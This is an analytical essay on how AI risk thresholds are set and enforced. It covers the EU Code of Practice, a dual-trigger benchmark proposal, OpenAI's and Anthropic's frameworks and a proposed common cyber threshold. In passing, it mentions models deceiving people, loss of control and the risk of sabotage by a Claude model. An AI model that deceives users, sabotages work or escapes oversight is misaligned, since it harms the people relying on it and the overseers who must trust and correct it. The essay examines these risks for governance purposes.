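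A power to block models would go well beyond the state laws. Its effect on thresholds would depend on the definition of "unsafe". If the government had to show that a model was likely to cause a certain amount of harm, it would need the estimates that companies now avoid publishing. If it only had to show that a model had a listed capability, it would in effect be applying its own capability threshold.

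### What the EU Code requires

The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) offers developers a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. For each major risk, a company must set measurable tiers that "are defined in terms of model capabilities", including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The tiers may also include the model's tendencies, risk estimates or other suitable measures. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached.

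A company therefore can't define a tier by expected deaths alone. The Code lets it use other criteria instead of tiers only if tiers don't suit the risk, and doesn't allow this for the four risks that every signatory must assess: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

The Code deals with harm through separate duties. The company must develop scenarios for each risk, build a risk model from them, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. It may proceed only if the risk is acceptable, and it must take this analysis into account when making that judgment.

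The estimate can be entirely in words. The Code's examples include a score such as "moderate" and a matrix entry such as "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". Two companies could both write "unlikely" for an attack that would kill 10,000 people, one meaning a yearly chance of 1 in 20 and the other 1 in 1,000. The first would expect 500 deaths a year and the second 10. Companies may also give ranges of percentages and euros, which would show the difference, but the Code doesn't require them.

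The Code still goes further than the American laws in connecting capabilities with harm. A company must justify how its tiers ensure that each risk, and the overall risk from the model, is acceptable. In its report to the AI Office, the company must give this justification for the particular model and list foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold.

Requiring a company to update its report when certain listed conditions are met could catch changes in the world that a capability threshold misses. Suppose a company argues that its model is safe because no known terrorist group has a trained microbiologist among its members. It could list a group recruiting one as a condition for updating the report. If a group then recruited two, the company would have to update its report, even though the model's test scores had stayed the same.

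The AI Office sees these reports nearly unredacted, while the public may get only a summary. The Commission's powers to demand information, access models or order recalls were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). An official who wants to challenge the word "unlikely" will need to know biology or hacking as well as law. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter backed a call to expand the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people, and urged it to pay technical staff far more than governments usually do.

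### A second trigger based on behaviour

The AI Act's extra duties apply only to models that pose systemic risk, so officials must first decide which models do. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a "dual-trigger" system for this decision. The study was written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre but does not represent the Commission's position.

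One trigger would be a model's general capability, and the other would be its results on safety benchmarks, which test whether it behaves harmfully, for instance by answering dangerous questions or deceiving people. Vanschoren argues that a highly capable model isn't necessarily dangerous and that a less capable one may be. On AI Luminate, a widely used benchmark, many models fail more than 10% of the time.

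To limit costs, he would test in two steps. Every model would first undergo inexpensive capability tests and a quick check for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that exceeded a capability threshold, raised a concern in the quick check or were meant for high-risk uses would undergo the full safety tests.

This plan partly undermines the argument for a second trigger. A model of modest general ability that readily explained how to make a nerve agent could fall below the capability threshold and raise no concern about manipulation or loss of control. Unless its developer intended it for a high-risk use, it would never undergo the weapons test that could reveal the problem.

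Vanschoren also doesn't specify whether a model must meet both triggers or only one. If 20 of 100 models pass the capability mark, 15 show harmful behaviour and 5 do both, requiring both triggers would cover 5 models, while requiring either would cover 30.

Even with both triggers, the test would be source-based, because behaviour is a property of the model. A model that answers 10% of dangerous questions might have a thousand users or a hundred million. A companion study proposes also considering a model's reach, which would tie the decision more closely to harm. Vanschoren acknowledges that many safety benchmarks are immature and cover few of the relevant dangers, and he wants experts to update them regularly.

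### OpenAI's two definitions of harm

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European rules. Its definition of systemic risk there includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the dollar threshold is at least a hundred times higher.

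The two documents have nearly identical thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, which suggests that OpenAI didn't derive them from these amounts. If it had, the thresholds should differ, since a model could presumably help someone cause $1 billion in damage well before it could help someone cause $100 billion. Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons repeats the High threshold about helping novices, including the comparison with the tools of 2021. Tier 3 for cyberattacks repeats the Critical threshold that Astra crossed.

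Neither document shows how OpenAI got from the amount of harm to the threshold, and changing the amount made almost no difference to the threshold. The same threshold might happen to suit both definitions, since a model that helps a novice make a known weapon could contribute to 60 deaths or to 6,000.

OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It publishes no figures and says it expresses the estimates through its risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable". Those tiers describe what a model can do, so estimates expressed this way add little to the capability assessment. OpenAI then accepts the remaining risk if it falls "within acceptable levels", which it does not define.

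Having two documents may also affect what a state can enforce. OpenAI names the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California's law. The rule to halt development of a Critical model appears only in the Preparedness Framework, so breaking it might not count as violating the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI could still face a penalty for misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic likewise keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the compliance framework it wrote for California.

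### Anthropic's case from benefits

Anthropic must use its regular risk reports to assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether a model's benefits justify it. This assessment is more relevant to a release decision than a capability threshold is, because the remaining risk depends on who can use the model and how well the safeguards work. The Code's rules on acceptable risk, by contrast, do not mention benefits.

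Anthropic has so far stated its main conclusions in words, such as "very low but not negligible" for the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, so readers have no probability to compare with the benefits.

A test based on benefits also sets no fixed limit on harm. Suppose a company accepts one expected death for every $50 million of benefit. A model worth $500 million a year could then cause 10 expected deaths a year, and a later one worth $50 billion a year could cause 1,000. The public would face a hundred times the risk under the same standard. Some people would accept that trade, as societies do with cars, but they would need to see the figures to know that a company was making it on their behalf.

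GovAI's Williams and Freund noted that Anthropic's move from fixed commitments to published assessments gives outsiders more information, but objected that the company still mostly judges its own work. An outside reviewer could check the reasoning in a risk report, but without a limit set in advance, the reviewer could not tell whether Anthropic had accepted more risk than it once promised to.

### A common cyber threshold that nobody can enforce

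In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a common minimum threshold that would require every developer to strengthen its safeguards once a model could sometimes complete the simulated attack on a corporate network. Each attempt would have a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The budget has to be fixed because a model that fails every attempt with 100 million tokens might succeed with more.

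This would be the lowest of several thresholds. Higher ones would cover models that find unknown flaws in real software on their own, and models that can break into well-defended targets from start to finish. Anterola and colleagues separate the two because a model can be much better at one than at the other. Automated systems have already found more than 200 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, but this does not show they could break into a hardened network.

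Anterola and colleagues do not base the threshold on their dollar estimate of added cybercrime, because many of the estimate's inputs are assumptions that better data could overturn. Even if the true figure were a tenth as large, models would still have gone from never completing the attack to sometimes completing it. They also prefer "more than zero" to a rate such as 5%, because they would have to defend any particular rate against people who wanted a different one.

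The resulting threshold is source-based because it doesn't specify an attacker, baseline, victim or amount of harm. This makes it easy to check and compare across companies, but it can't be used to determine how much protection a model needs after crossing it. Anterola and colleagues instead use their harm estimate to calculate how far a company would have to restrict access. They do not treat the threshold as a rule about release.

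They describe the threshold as "verifiable now but not yet enforceable". An outside tester could run the simulated attack today. Checking whether a company's safeguards were good enough would require knowing how often its identity checks let in the wrong people, how often users get around its filters, and how well it protects the model's weights. No existing body can both demand this information from every company and punish those that miss a shared standard. California can penalise a company only for breaking the company's own framework or the law's reporting rules. Anterola and colleagues think the EU Code or a successor to California's law could eventually fill the gap.

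If a company wrote the common threshold into its own legal framework, along with the safeguards it would add, California could already penalise it for ignoring them. The threshold also seems to fit the EU Code, which requires measurable tiers based on capabilities. But adoption would be voluntary, and under California's law the company could later remove the threshold by publishing a justification. A company that feared losing customers to a less careful competitor would have little reason to adopt it first.
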